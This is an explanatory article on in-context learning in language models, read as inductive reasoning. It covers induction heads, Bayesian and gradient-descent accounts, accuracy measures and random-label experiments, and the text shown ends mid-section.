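# In-context learning as inductive reasoning, and its limits on tasks that need precise behaviour

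## What do "in-context learning" and "inductive reasoning" mean?

In-context learning is a large language model's ability to pick up a task from a few worked examples or a written instruction in its input, without any change to the model itself. For example, given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model supplies the French for the fourth. Because the model goes from particular cases to a new one, researchers often describe this as inductive reasoning, the philosophers' term for inference from the observed to the unobserved. Whether the description fits depends partly on what happens inside the model and partly on what induction is, which philosophers agree on less than machine-learning researchers tend to assume.

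### How a text predictor takes up a task

A large language model takes a text, cut into tokens (words or fragments of words), and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a longer answer, software picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the network's numerical parameters. Developers set the weights in pretraining, when an optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts them to give higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in an enormous body of text. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with which most accounts of in-context learning begin, has 175 billion weights. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) reports that it was pretrained on 300 billion tokens.

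Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe two ways of adapting such a predictor to a particular task. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of the task, which changes the model's weights. Prompting leaves the weights frozen and puts a description of the task into the prompt, the text that the model receives and continues. The earliest attempts at prompting, with GPT-2 in 2019, gave poor results. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made in-context learning widely known in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, and gave it its name and most of its vocabulary. A demonstration is one worked input-output pair in the prompt. Zero-shot prompting gives the model an instruction but no demonstrations, one-shot prompting gives it one demonstration, and few-shot prompting gives it several. For GPT-3, "several" typically meant 10 to 100, because its context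 window, the longest text it could take in at once, held 2,048 tokens. Fine-tuning typically used thousands of examples, and sometimes hundreds of thousands.

More demonstrations usually helped. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with a few dozen. The demonstrations presumably helped by showing something such as the form an answer should take, since nobody can work out the answer to one trivia question from the answers to others. Brown and colleagues similarly note that even a person asked for a table of world records for the 200m dash may be unsure what it should contain or how it should look. In another of their tests, the model had to strip random symbols out of a word, which is more like a procedure one could learn from examples. Accuracy on this test also rose with the number of demonstrations,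 most steeply in the largest models. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 was learning such tasks from scratch or recognising patterns from its training, and they meant their terms to be neutral between the two.

In all these cases the model answered without writing out intermediate steps. Chain-of-thought prompting, which *Dive into Deep Learning* credits to Wei and colleagues (2022), uses demonstrations that contain a question, the intermediate reasoning steps and then the answer. The model imitates this format and writes out its own steps. Those steps become part of the text from which it predicts the answer, so they can change the answer. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which produce long chains of thought before answering without any demonstration.

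Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024), in *An Incomplete Loop*, give a compact notation for all this. The model samples its output from

p(y | x, D)

where x is the new input, y the output, and D whatever in the prompt specifies the task. In few-shot prompting D is the set of demonstrations, D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ)}. Suppose the demonstrations are 5 → 28 and 0 → 3, and the new input is −3. If the model has taken up the function y = 5x + 3, most of the probability should sit on −12. The weights do not appear in the expression because they are the same for every prompt; everything that makes today's task different from yesterday's has to come in through D and x. Nor is there a term for the rule. The expression relates old cases to a new answer, and it is silent on whether anything like "multiply by five and add three" comes up on the way.

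### Deduction, induction, abduction

Philosophers usually sort inferences into deduction, induction and abduction. If the premises of a deduction are true, its conclusion must be true. For example, if all As are Bs and this is an A, then this is a B. Induction and abduction give no such guarantee, because their conclusions go beyond the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives an example of induction in which 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, Louise is a Flemish college student, and one infers that she speaks both. Its example of abduction concerns Tim and Harry, who ended their friendship after a terrible row. Somebody has just seen them jogging together, and one concludes that they have made up because that is the best explanation. On this account, abduction appeals to how well a hypothesis explains the facts, whereas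 induction appeals only to observed frequencies.

Liu and colleagues map deduction, induction and abduction onto ways of prompting a model. Following an instruction ("apply y = 5x + 3 to −3") counts as deduction, since the model is given the rule and only has to apply it. Few-shot prompting counts as induction. For abduction they use instruction inference: the model proposes hypotheses about the task in words or symbols, a score is used to select the one that best fits the demonstrations, and that hypothesis is added to the prompt as an instruction. They drew the distinction to test whether the three abilities go together in the GPT and Llama models of the time, and found that induction and abduction mostly did not.

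The mapping is one proposal, and its boundary between induction and abduction is the least secure part. Someone who has seen many gray elephants and no others may conclude that all elephants are gray because that would best explain the observations, which turns a textbook induction into an abduction. Gilbert Harman argued in 1965 that induction is a special type of abduction. The origin of the term does not help much either. The notion of abduction comes from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, but Douven (2025), in *Supplement to Abduction*, finds no reference to a best explanation anywhere in Peirce's writings on it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the disagreement and note that other researchers have used much the same procedure of proposing and testing hypotheses and called it inductive reasoning. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) is one example.

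The mapping should also be read with caution because it classifies prompts, and a prompt doesn't determine how the model solves the problem. A few-shot prompt poses an inductive problem, but the model may or may not solve it by forming a hypothesis internally and testing it against the demonstrations.

### Two senses of induction

Much of the disagreement over in-context learning comes from people using "induction" in two senses. In the weak sense, a system performs induction if it predicts new cases from old ones. In the strong sense, it must do this by forming a general rule from the old cases and applying it to the new ones.

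Philosophers have used both senses. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* quotes the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines induction as inferring "a general law or principle" from particular instances. This is the strong sense or close to it, and the entry criticises the definition as too narrow. John Stuart Mill and Rudolf Carnap held different versions of the view that the primary form of induction goes directly from particular cases to another particular case. For example, if all observed emeralds have been green, one can infer that the next one will be green without first concluding that all emeralds are. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction*, which replaced the older entry, includes both inferences to the unobserved and inferences to general laws.

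In the weak sense, induction requires only predicting new cases from old ones, without forming a general rule. A program that labels film reviews as positive or negative by copying the label of the most similar example does this, often quite well, though it uses no general statement about film reviews. David Hume, whose argument of 1739 is the source of the modern problem of induction, thought that humans were in a somewhat similar position. On Henderson's reconstruction, he held that experience of things that regularly occur together produces a habit of expecting one on seeing the other, and that this expectation does not come from any chain of reasoning. So a model that only continues a surface pattern may still be doing induction in a sense Hume would have recognised, although he would hardly have called it reasoning.

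People who deny that language models reason inductively generally mean it in the strong sense. Qiu and colleagues, for instance, define inductive reasoning as the ability to derive underlying principles from a handful of observations and then generalise to novel situations. The rule need not be in words. Children who say "two wugs" of an unfamiliar creature seem to have a rule for English plurals long before they can state it. A system could also write down a good rule without using it to reach its answer.

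In practice, the two senses lead to different expectations. A program that copies from similar cases should do well on inputs close to the demonstrations and get worse under distribution shift, when the test inputs differ in kind from those in the prompt. A rule like "take the first item of the list" works just as well on a list of three thousand items as on a list of three.

### Many rules fit the same examples

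Forming a rule from cases is difficult because any finite set of cases is compatible with more than one rule. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Hume uses bread as an example in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Bread has nourished us so far, and we expect the next loaf to do the same, but we can suppose without contradiction that it will not. We cannot justify this expectation by pointing out that similar ones have been right before, because that argument assumes that the future will be like the past.

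Experiments on language models mostly escape this worry, because the experimenter chooses a rule and uses it to produce the test items, so the unseen cases do resemble the seen ones. A twentieth-century version of the problem, due to Nelson Goodman, is harder to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains it with an invented predicate, "grue", which applies to a thing if it is green and somebody examines it before some future time t, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses predict different colours for the first emerald examined after t. Infinitely many other predicates of this sort would fit the evidence just as well.

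Goodman's answer was that people prefer "green" because they have used it in so many earlier predictions; it is, in his word, entrenched. Whatever one thinks of that as philosophy, it locates the preference outside the emeralds. Something similar has to hold for a language model. If it settles on one rule out of the many that fit its demonstrations, the demonstrations cannot be what tipped the balance, and the obvious candidate is what pretraining has left in the weights. (Bayesian accounts of in-context learning treat this preference as a prior probability.)

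Researchers can still design tasks in which the examples are enough by limiting the possible rules. A rule is identifiable when it is the only one under consideration that fits the demonstrations. The two demonstrations 5 → 28 and 0 → 3 identify y = 5x + 3 if only straight lines are allowed, because two points fix a line. If quadratics are also allowed, the demonstrations no longer identify the rule, because y = 5x + 3 + c·x(x − 5) passes through both points for every value of c. For the input −3, the output is −12 if c = 0 and 12 if c = 1. If every possible function is allowed, no finite number of demonstrations is enough.

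Lists of numbers make the point without algebra. Suppose a prompt contains these demonstrations:

- [2, 5, 9] → 2
- [1, 8, 4] → 1
- [3, 6, 4] → 3

"Take the first item" and "take the smallest item" both fit all of these demonstrations. Qiu and colleagues use this pair of rules to illustrate how a person might revise a hypothesis. A demonstration like [7, 1, 5] → 7 forces the revision because it rules out "take the smallest item", which would give 1. If the experimenter leaves it out and uses [7, 1, 5] as the test, a model that answers 1 has made no inductive mistake. The fault lies with the test, because the demonstrations allow the rule the model chose.

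Even the fourth demonstration does not settle which rule is meant. "Take the first item that is below ten" also fits all four lists, and it differs from "take the first item" only on lists like [12, 4, 9]. Hardly anyone would think of this rule, but this is Goodman's point again, because only our sense of what is simple or usual rules it out. The more natural confusion, between taking the first item and taking the smallest, tends to clear up quickly when the lists are chosen at random. If a list holds three different numbers in random order, the first is also the smallest one time in three, so three such demonstrations in a row fail to separate the two rules in only one prompt in 27. Carelessly chosen lists might all be in ascending order, in which case they would never separate the two rules.

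### Why average scores can mislead

By the same arithmetic, a model that wrongly follows "take the smallest item" will give the correct output on about a third of random three-item test lists, and on every list in ascending order. Partial success is therefore weak evidence that the model has the right rule.

This matters a great deal for tasks that need precise behaviour, meaning output that must follow an exact rule on every input, such as arithmetic or converting dates to a fixed format. It hardly matters for many other uses of language models, such as translation, where the output can be a little off and still be useful. Qiu and colleagues use two measures. Raw accuracy is the share of unseen items the model gets right in each task, averaged over all tasks. Task accuracy is the share of tasks in which the model gets every unseen item right.

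Task accuracy can be much lower than raw accuracy. If a model gets each item right with probability 0.95, and its errors are independent, it gets ten items in a row right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To get all ten right 95% of the time, it would need about 99.5% accuracy on each item. Real errors often cluster, though, so a user can't work out task accuracy from raw accuracy alone. With ten items per task, a model with 95% raw accuracy could have a task accuracy as high as 95%, if all the errors fall in a few tasks that it gets completely wrong, or as low as 50%, if half the tasks contain exactly one error each.

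Qiu and colleagues reported both figures for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now several model generations old. On MiniSCAN, where the model translates made-up commands into sequences of outputs after seeing 14 examples, it reached a raw accuracy of 61.7% and a task accuracy of zero when answering directly. On List Functions, a collection of list rules of the kind described above, the figures were 65.1% and 39.6%. Qiu and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that the model reached some correct answers without the expected computation. That suspicion is reasonable, but the gap doesn't prove it, because a model that had the right rule for MiniSCAN and made random errors on four in ten items would also almost never get a whole task right.

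On List Functions, GPT-4 got 65% of test items right and nearly 40% of tasks fully right. If its errors were independent, only about 28% of tasks would be fully right, even with just three test items per task. Its errors must have clustered, with some functions entirely right and others mostly wrong. This is roughly what we would expect if the model found the rule in some tasks and missed it, or settled on a similar rule, in the rest. But a model that copied patterns, and found some functions easier to copy than others, would also produce this result.

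## How can a model with fixed weights learn from its prompt?

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. These intermediate vectors, called activations, vary with the prompt while the model's weights stay fixed, so whatever the model picks up from its demonstrations has to be in the activations.

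Tokens affect one another through attention. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes three further vectors for every token, called the query, key and value. To update a token, the head compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens so far. It then adds in their values, giving most weight to the tokens whose keys match best. Most transformers also have a feed-forward network in each layer, which processes each token's vector separately. Researchers disagree about what these components compute when the prompt contains demonstrations. Proposals range from copying earlier text to fitting a statistical model.

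### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic, makes the simplest proposal, which is based on induction heads. An induction head is an attention head that completes repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the head makes B more likely after the next A. For example, suppose a story contains the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "Durs" and "ley". When the model reads "Durs" for the second time, the induction head makes "ley" more likely to come next. To do this, it relies on another attention head in an earlier layer.

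1. In the earlier layer, a head copies information about each token into the token after it. The vector at the first "ley" now records that "Durs" came just before.
2. In the later layer, the induction head at the second "Durs" forms a query that matches any position whose preceding token was "Durs". The best match is the first "ley".
3. The induction head copies "ley" from there into its output, which raises the probability of "ley" as the next token.

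A single layer of ordinary attention cannot do this, because the key at "ley" has to depend on the token before it, and only an earlier layer can put that information there. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in pretraining. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing attention heads on repeated random sequences.

Their evidence uses a broader measure of in-context learning than accuracy on few-shot tasks. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so better predictions mean lower loss. The in-context learning score is how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training, the score was below 0.15 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It rose abruptly to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there. A gap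 of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability late in the text as near the start. Induction heads formed in the same window across dozens of models, but neither change occurred in models with one layer.

Two interventions show that the link between induction heads and in-context learning is more than a coincidence of timing, at least in small models. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a key could include information about the preceding token, one-layer models acquired in-context learning too. When they removed induction heads from small models built only from attention layers, almost all of the in-context learning disappeared. They did not run removals on their largest models, so the evidence there is correlational. Some other development, such as the model first learning to combine its layers, might have produced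 both the heads and the improvement. They rate the strength of the case that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as medium.

Even if that case is right, it concerns the score, which a model can improve by copying names from earlier in a story. Such copying can also make predictions worse. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before it is followed by "Potter". As induction heads formed, models got worse at predicting "Potter" at that point because they now predicted another "Dursley". Copying also fails on the earlier list task. The demonstrations' outputs are 2, 1 and 3, so repeating them cannot produce 7, the correct answer for [7, 1, 5] under the rule "take the first item".

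Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models contain fuzzier versions of the circuit, which match tokens that are similar in some respect as well as identical ones. They observed some induction heads taking part in quite abstract behaviour. For the list task, though, a head would have to match on something like "the item after the opening bracket", which already contains most of the rule. We would still have to explain why the model should match on that feature rather than on "the lowest number", which is the original inductive problem. The name "induction head" is an analogy to inductive reasoning, and it is a fair one for the literal version of the circuit if induction is meant in the weak sense.

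### Implicit Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a document usually sticks to one kind of thing. Short biographies on Wikipedia, for instance, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model that can tell it is in such a biography will predict the next word better. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property of a document its concept. On their account, few-shot prompting exploits the same ability. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the model infers the concept that the lines share and continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". As a formula:

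p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The prediction is an average of each concept's prediction, weighted by the concept's posterior (its probability given the prompt). By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the concept's prior (its probability before the prompt) times the probability of the prompt under that concept.

The list task shows how the weights move. Suppose that only two concepts are possible, "first item" with a prior of 0.2 and "smallest item" with a prior of 0.8. Suppose also that demonstrations contain errors: where the two rules disagree, a demonstration shows the other rule's answer 5% of the time. The case [2, 5, 9] → 2 is equally probable under both rules, so it leaves "first item" at 0.2, and so do any number of similar cases. The case [7, 1, 5] → 7 has probability 0.95 under "first item" and 0.05 under "smallest item".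 After one such deciding case the posterior of "first item" is

0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.19 / 0.23 ≈ 0.83

Each further deciding case multiplies the odds by 19.

| Deciding cases in the prompt | Posterior of "first item" | Probability of the first item as the next answer, where the rules disagree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| One | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Two | 0.99 | 0.94 |

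A few well-chosen demonstrations can therefore overturn a strong preference that a hundred badly chosen ones would leave unchanged. Goodman attributed this preference to entrenchment; here it is a prior probability fixed by pretraining. A concept with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the prompt contains.

Xie and colleagues proved a version of this for an artificial language. A hidden Markov model generates each document by moving through a chain of hidden states that emit tokens with set probabilities, and the concept determines how likely each state is to follow another. Prompts are unusual text in this language because of the abrupt joins between demonstrations, just as real biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The most probable output still converges to the right one as demonstrations accumulate, if each demonstration provides more information about the concept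 than the joins remove. The weight of every rival concept then shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations. The proof assumes that pretraining included the right concept and that the predictor fits the pretraining distribution perfectly. As *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, it does not show that arbitrary prompts in natural language trigger Bayesian inference.

To test the idea on real networks, Xie and colleagues built GINC, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens generated from five concepts. Transformers trained on it learned in context, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. With 64 demonstrations of ten tokens each and a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 4-layer transformer reached 60.2%, a 12-layer one 81.2% and a 16-layer one 84.7%. The 12-layer and 16-layer models had the same loss on pretraining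 text, so the 16-layer model's higher accuracy did not come from predicting that text better. An LSTM, an older type of network without attention, did best at 95.8%, which is evidence against the view that in-context learning depends on attention heads.

In-context learning failed when the pretraining documents all came from a single concept, and also when their transitions were random. It failed again when the prompts came from five new concepts that were absent from pretraining. This last failure is what one would expect from a model that selects among known concepts and cannot form new ones. (Whether language models have the same limit is the dispute over task recognition and task learning.)

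### Do language models update as a Bayesian would?

In the list calculation the order of the demonstrations makes no difference, since only the number of deciding cases counts. Statisticians call such data exchangeable. On GINC, by contrast, reordering the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, and GPT-3 is known to be similarly sensitive. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned a closely related requirement into a test. For exchangeable data, Bayesian predictions must have the martingale property:

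p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) for every k

Given n observations, the prediction for the next one must equal the prediction for any later one. Informally, a predictor must not learn anything, on average, from data it generated itself. The list example satisfies this condition. The probability of "first item" starts at 0.2, and the predictor generates the answer to a deciding case. With probability 0.23 it generates the first item, which raises the probability of "first item" to 0.83. With probability 0.77 it generates the smallest item, which lowers the probability of "first item" to about 0.01. The probability-weighted average of the two results is exactly 0.2.

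Falck and colleagues gave models a series of observations, had them generate more, and checked whether the statistics of the continuations stayed within the range that a Bayesian reference model would produce. The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4. After 50 simulated coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more frequent when they generated 100 more. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even on short continuations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test that used short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

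The failures on long continuations are the least damaging. As Falck and colleagues note, a model with a small probability of departing from the right procedure at each step will very probably do so somewhere in a long continuation. At 1% per step, the chance over 100 steps is 63%. The failures on short continuations are harder to dismiss, although they come from models released between 2020 and 2023, on tasks that amount to generating random data. Falck and colleagues also suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have done worse on coin flips than the larger GPT-3 because OpenAI had tuned them to follow instructions.

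Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept the violations and ask how much they worsen predictions. They measure a model's extra log loss per prediction compared with an exact Bayesian predictor, in bits, where guessing a fair coin flip gives a loss of one bit. After 256 observations, Qwen2.5-7B's extra loss was 0.020 bits on binary sequences and 0.039 on sequences of four symbols. For the 14-billion-weight version, it was 0.011 and 0.022. These figures mix a 1% share of uniform guessing into the model's predictions. They also proved that averaging a model's predictions over different orders of the same data never raises the expected loss, which makes averaging a partial remedy for order sensitivity.

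These differences from the Bayesian answer are small, but after 256 observations almost any method based on counting would come close to it. On short sequences, which distinguish the methods better, Chlon and colleagues found the models closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the raw observed frequencies, which give a symbol zero probability until it has occurred. This test is also easy to pass, because adding one to every count avoids the zeros too.

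Newer tests have had mixed results. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in context. Its average prediction drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. A stable average is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it, and repeating an answer is rather different from learning a task. In *BayesBench* (2026), models predicted the flips of a biased coin over 100 observations. If 75 of the flips were heads, a Bayesian who began with no preference among biases would put the probability of another head at 76/102, or about 0.75. The models' predictions generally moved in the right direction, and larger models separated the biases more clearly. But smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5, while those of larger models often went too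 far towards 0 or 1.

Language models therefore do not carry out exact Bayesian inference. Some models can still be described as approximately Bayesian on some simple tasks, but how good the approximation is has to be measured in each case.

### Fitting a function in the forward pass

A different line of work asks what procedure a network could run in a forward pass, meaning one run of the prompt through its layers. The standard test case is linear regression, because statisticians know exactly what the best procedure is. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer of 9.5 million weights from scratch on nothing but regression problems. Each problem had a hidden list of 20 random numbers, w, and each demonstration paired an input x, also 20 numbers, with the output

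y = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

The network then had to predict y for a new x. Least squares, a standard method, picks the w with the smallest squared error on the demonstrations. It predicts y exactly once it has 20 demonstrations without noise, the minimum needed to identify w. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

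The network could not have done this from memory. Training included 32 million values of w, and even the best of them would give an average error of about 0.2 on a new problem. Garg and colleagues also trained a network on only 10,000 values of w, the best of which would give an average error of about 0.5, and it was about as accurate as the first. So the network must compute something from the demonstrations that works for functions it was not trained on.

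Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, tried to identify the computation by comparing a similar transformer's predictions with those of textbook methods. On eight-dimensional problems without noise, its predictions almost matched those of least squares and were much further from those of a nearest-neighbour method, which averages the outputs of the most similar demonstrations. With fewer than eight demonstrations, many values of w fit perfectly. Least squares by convention takes the smallest, and the transformer's predictions were consistent with that choice. With noise in the outputs, the best match was ridge regression, a variant of least squares that pulls w towards zero, with the strength of pull that a Bayesian would choose for that level of noise. The Bayesian and learning-algorithm accounts are compatible in this setting, because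 Bayes' rule specifies the ideal predictions and regression is a way of computing them. However, the best match depended on the network's size. One-layer networks were closest to a single step of gradient descent, those with two to four layers to ridge regression, and only those with eight or more to least squares.

Gradient descent is the procedure that developers use to set a network's weights, so it may seem odd to find it inside a network whose weights are fixed. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how attention can imitate it. Take the demonstrations 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the new input 3, and the model y = wx. Gradient descent starts from some w, say 0, and changes it in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. With N demonstrations and a step size η, one step from 0 gives

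w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ

For η = 0.4 this is 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, and the prediction for 3 is 2 × 3 = 6. (The step size here is a lucky one; usually it takes several steps.) Now multiply in a different order:

prediction = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢx) = 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6

Each product xᵢx measures how well a demonstration's input (the key) matches the new input (the query). Each yᵢ is a value, and an attention head adds the sum of the values, weighted by these products, to the new token's vector. So one attention layer can compute the equivalent of one step of gradient descent, and a stack of layers can compute several steps, without changing any of the network's weights.

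The exact equivalence requires linear attention, which omits the step that normally turns match scores into proportions. Von Oswald and colleagues proved it for inputs of any dimension. When they trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems, it learned essentially the same weights as their construction. The construction also requires each input and its output to be in the same token. When the two were given as separate tokens, trained transformers first combined them, much like the copying step that an induction head relies on. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads may be a special case of their mechanism, but they expect the mechanism to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

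### From small transformers to language models

All of these regression results come from small transformers trained to solve regression problems, whereas language models are trained on text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared in-context learning in LLaMA-7B with actual gradient descent on the same demonstrations. The two changed the model's output distribution in different ways and differed in how sensitive they were to the order of the demonstrations. Shen and colleagues regard the equivalence of in-context learning and gradient descent as an open hypothesis. Their comparison counts against the claim that language models run gradient descent, but the models may still fit functions by some other method.

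Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, tested function fitting in ordinary language models, mainly the 8-, 14- and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen-3 from 2025. They drew random functions from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves or surfaces. A setting called the kernel determines how smooth the functions are. They drew 200 functions for each of four kernels and for inputs of one to four numbers, added noise, and gave the model up to 49 input-output pairs as plain text. The model had to reply with only a number. They compared its mean absolute error with that of two references: Gaussian-process regression, which is given the type of function in advance and should be close to the best possible, and a one-nearest-neighbour rule, which returns the output of the closest input so far.

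Qwen-3's errors were well below those of the nearest-neighbour rule and generally approached those of Gaussian-process regression as the number of demonstrations grew. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions did about equally well, and both did better than the 8-billion one. Other families did worse. Of the Llama models, only the 70-billion version ever beat the nearest-neighbour rule, and only occasionally. The Gemma models did better than the Llama models. The two Mistral models did very poorly, and the larger was apparently much worse than the smaller.

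Akata and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models fit the functions rather than simply retrieving earlier values, but the nearest-neighbour rule is a weak baseline. Both the functions' values and the noise have a variance of 0.001. A program that always answered zero, the long-run average, would therefore have a mean absolute error of about 0.036, while one that knew the function perfectly would still be off by about 0.025. The nearest-neighbour rule cannot do better than 0.036 even with a neighbour at almost the same spot, because the copied value and the target each contain noise. A model could therefore beat the rule just by staying near the average.

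Closeness to Gaussian-process regression is better evidence, particularly for smooth functions, where there is more to learn. But Akata and colleagues saw no noticeable difference in error between one-number and four-number inputs. Forty-nine points cover a four-dimensional space much more sparsely than they cover a line, so a system that was fitting the functions should have made larger errors in four dimensions. The study makes it plausible that some language models do regression in context, though the strength of the result depends a good deal on the model family.

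It also examined the models' priors over functions. For inputs of a single number, the models' predictions fitted a prior that favours rough functions, whereas people tend to expect smooth ones. This is partly an artefact, because rough priors allow a wider spread of predictions and so give almost any set of predictions a better score. When Akata and colleagues ran the same analysis on predictions from a smooth Gaussian process, those looked rough too. Fine-tuning on smooth functions gave clearer results. It brought errors on new functions of the same type closer to the Gaussian-process reference, as it should if the model's prior is stored in its weights.

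### Does the network contain a rule?

Accuracy alone cannot establish that a network doing regression is performing induction in the strong sense, even though it seems to find a general rule, w, and apply it. The arithmetic for the input 3 shows why, because it can be done in two orders. In one, gradient descent finds the slope 2 and applies it to 3. In the other, an attention head weights each earlier output by how well its input matches the new one and adds up the results, without ever computing the slope. The two methods give the same answer for every input. The attention version resembles the program that labels a film review by copying from similar ones, except that it combines all the cases, using the weights needed to match gradient descent's answer.

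The Bayesian account has a similar gap. Bruno de Finetti's theorem, which Falck and colleagues use in their argument, shows that any predictor that treats data as exchangeable behaves as if it were averaging over a hidden parameter. But a network could satisfy Xie and colleagues' formula perfectly without any part of its activations representing a concept. The account supports induction in the strong sense only if some part does, and even then the network would be choosing among general patterns it had already learned in pretraining.

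Some evidence from inside a network favours the strong sense. Akyürek and colleagues trained a transformer on four-dimensional regression, froze it, and then trained a probe, a small separate network, to recover quantities from its activations. The probe could recover Σ yᵢxᵢ, which least squares needs to compute w, from around layer 7, and the least-squares estimate of w from around layer 12. The textbook method would compute them in the same order. As a check, they trained another transformer on problems where w never changed, so there was nothing to infer, and probes did much worse at recovering the intermediate quantities. Akyürek and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. A probe shows that the information is present, but the network might still compute its answer another way. A toy regression network is also very different from a language model with a prompt full of text.

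A rule like y = w·x holds for inputs of any size, so testing a model on unusual inputs helps show whether it has learned the rule. In Garg and colleagues' transformer, the error hardly rose when the new input was between a sixteenth of and twice the usual size, and it rose slowly outside that range. The error also stayed low when the new input came from a different region of space than the demonstrations. Copying from neighbouring demonstrations would do much worse. But a program that computed w and multiplied the input by it would not get worse with size, and its error after 40 demonstrations would be zero, whereas the transformer's was 0.0006. That is excellent for estimating a quantity, but in a task that needs precise behaviour, a small error on every input can make every output wrong.

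## Does the model learn a new task or recognise a familiar one?

Suppose a prompt contains a few film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review. The model might work out from the examples what separates the two groups. Or it might only recognise that the prompt is about sentiment, a task it saw many times in pretraining, and label the new review as it would have done anyway. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call the first task learning and the second task recognition. Researchers still disagree about which contributes more to in-context learning, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, describes the view that models retrieve tasks they already know as the position of one camp.

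Pan and colleagues give a precise condition for task recognition alone:

p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

The prediction depends on which inputs and which labels appear in the demonstrations, but not on which label goes with which input. Shuffling the labels among the inputs would test this.

### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the label of every demonstration with one drawn at random from the possible labels. They tested six models, ranging from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets for most models, but only six for the two largest. They took each model's answer in two ways, first as the label that was most probable given the input, and then as the label that made the input most probable.

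Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly every case, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Demonstrations with random labels were usually still much better than none. Other changes lowered performance more. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with unrelated sentences from another source, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups they examined. When they used random English words as labels, it fell by 5 to 16 points in models that predicted the label from the input. So the demonstrations helped mainly by showing the subject matter, the possible answers and the format. Min and colleagues took their results to suggest that models do not learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning means capturing the relation between inputs and labels. They added that models do learn in a broader sense, because the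 models adapt to the kind of input and answer shown.

Some effects were larger than the averages. On a dataset of financial news, GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, scored nearly 14 points lower with random labels. Its classification performance also fell by nearly 10 points when every label was wrong.

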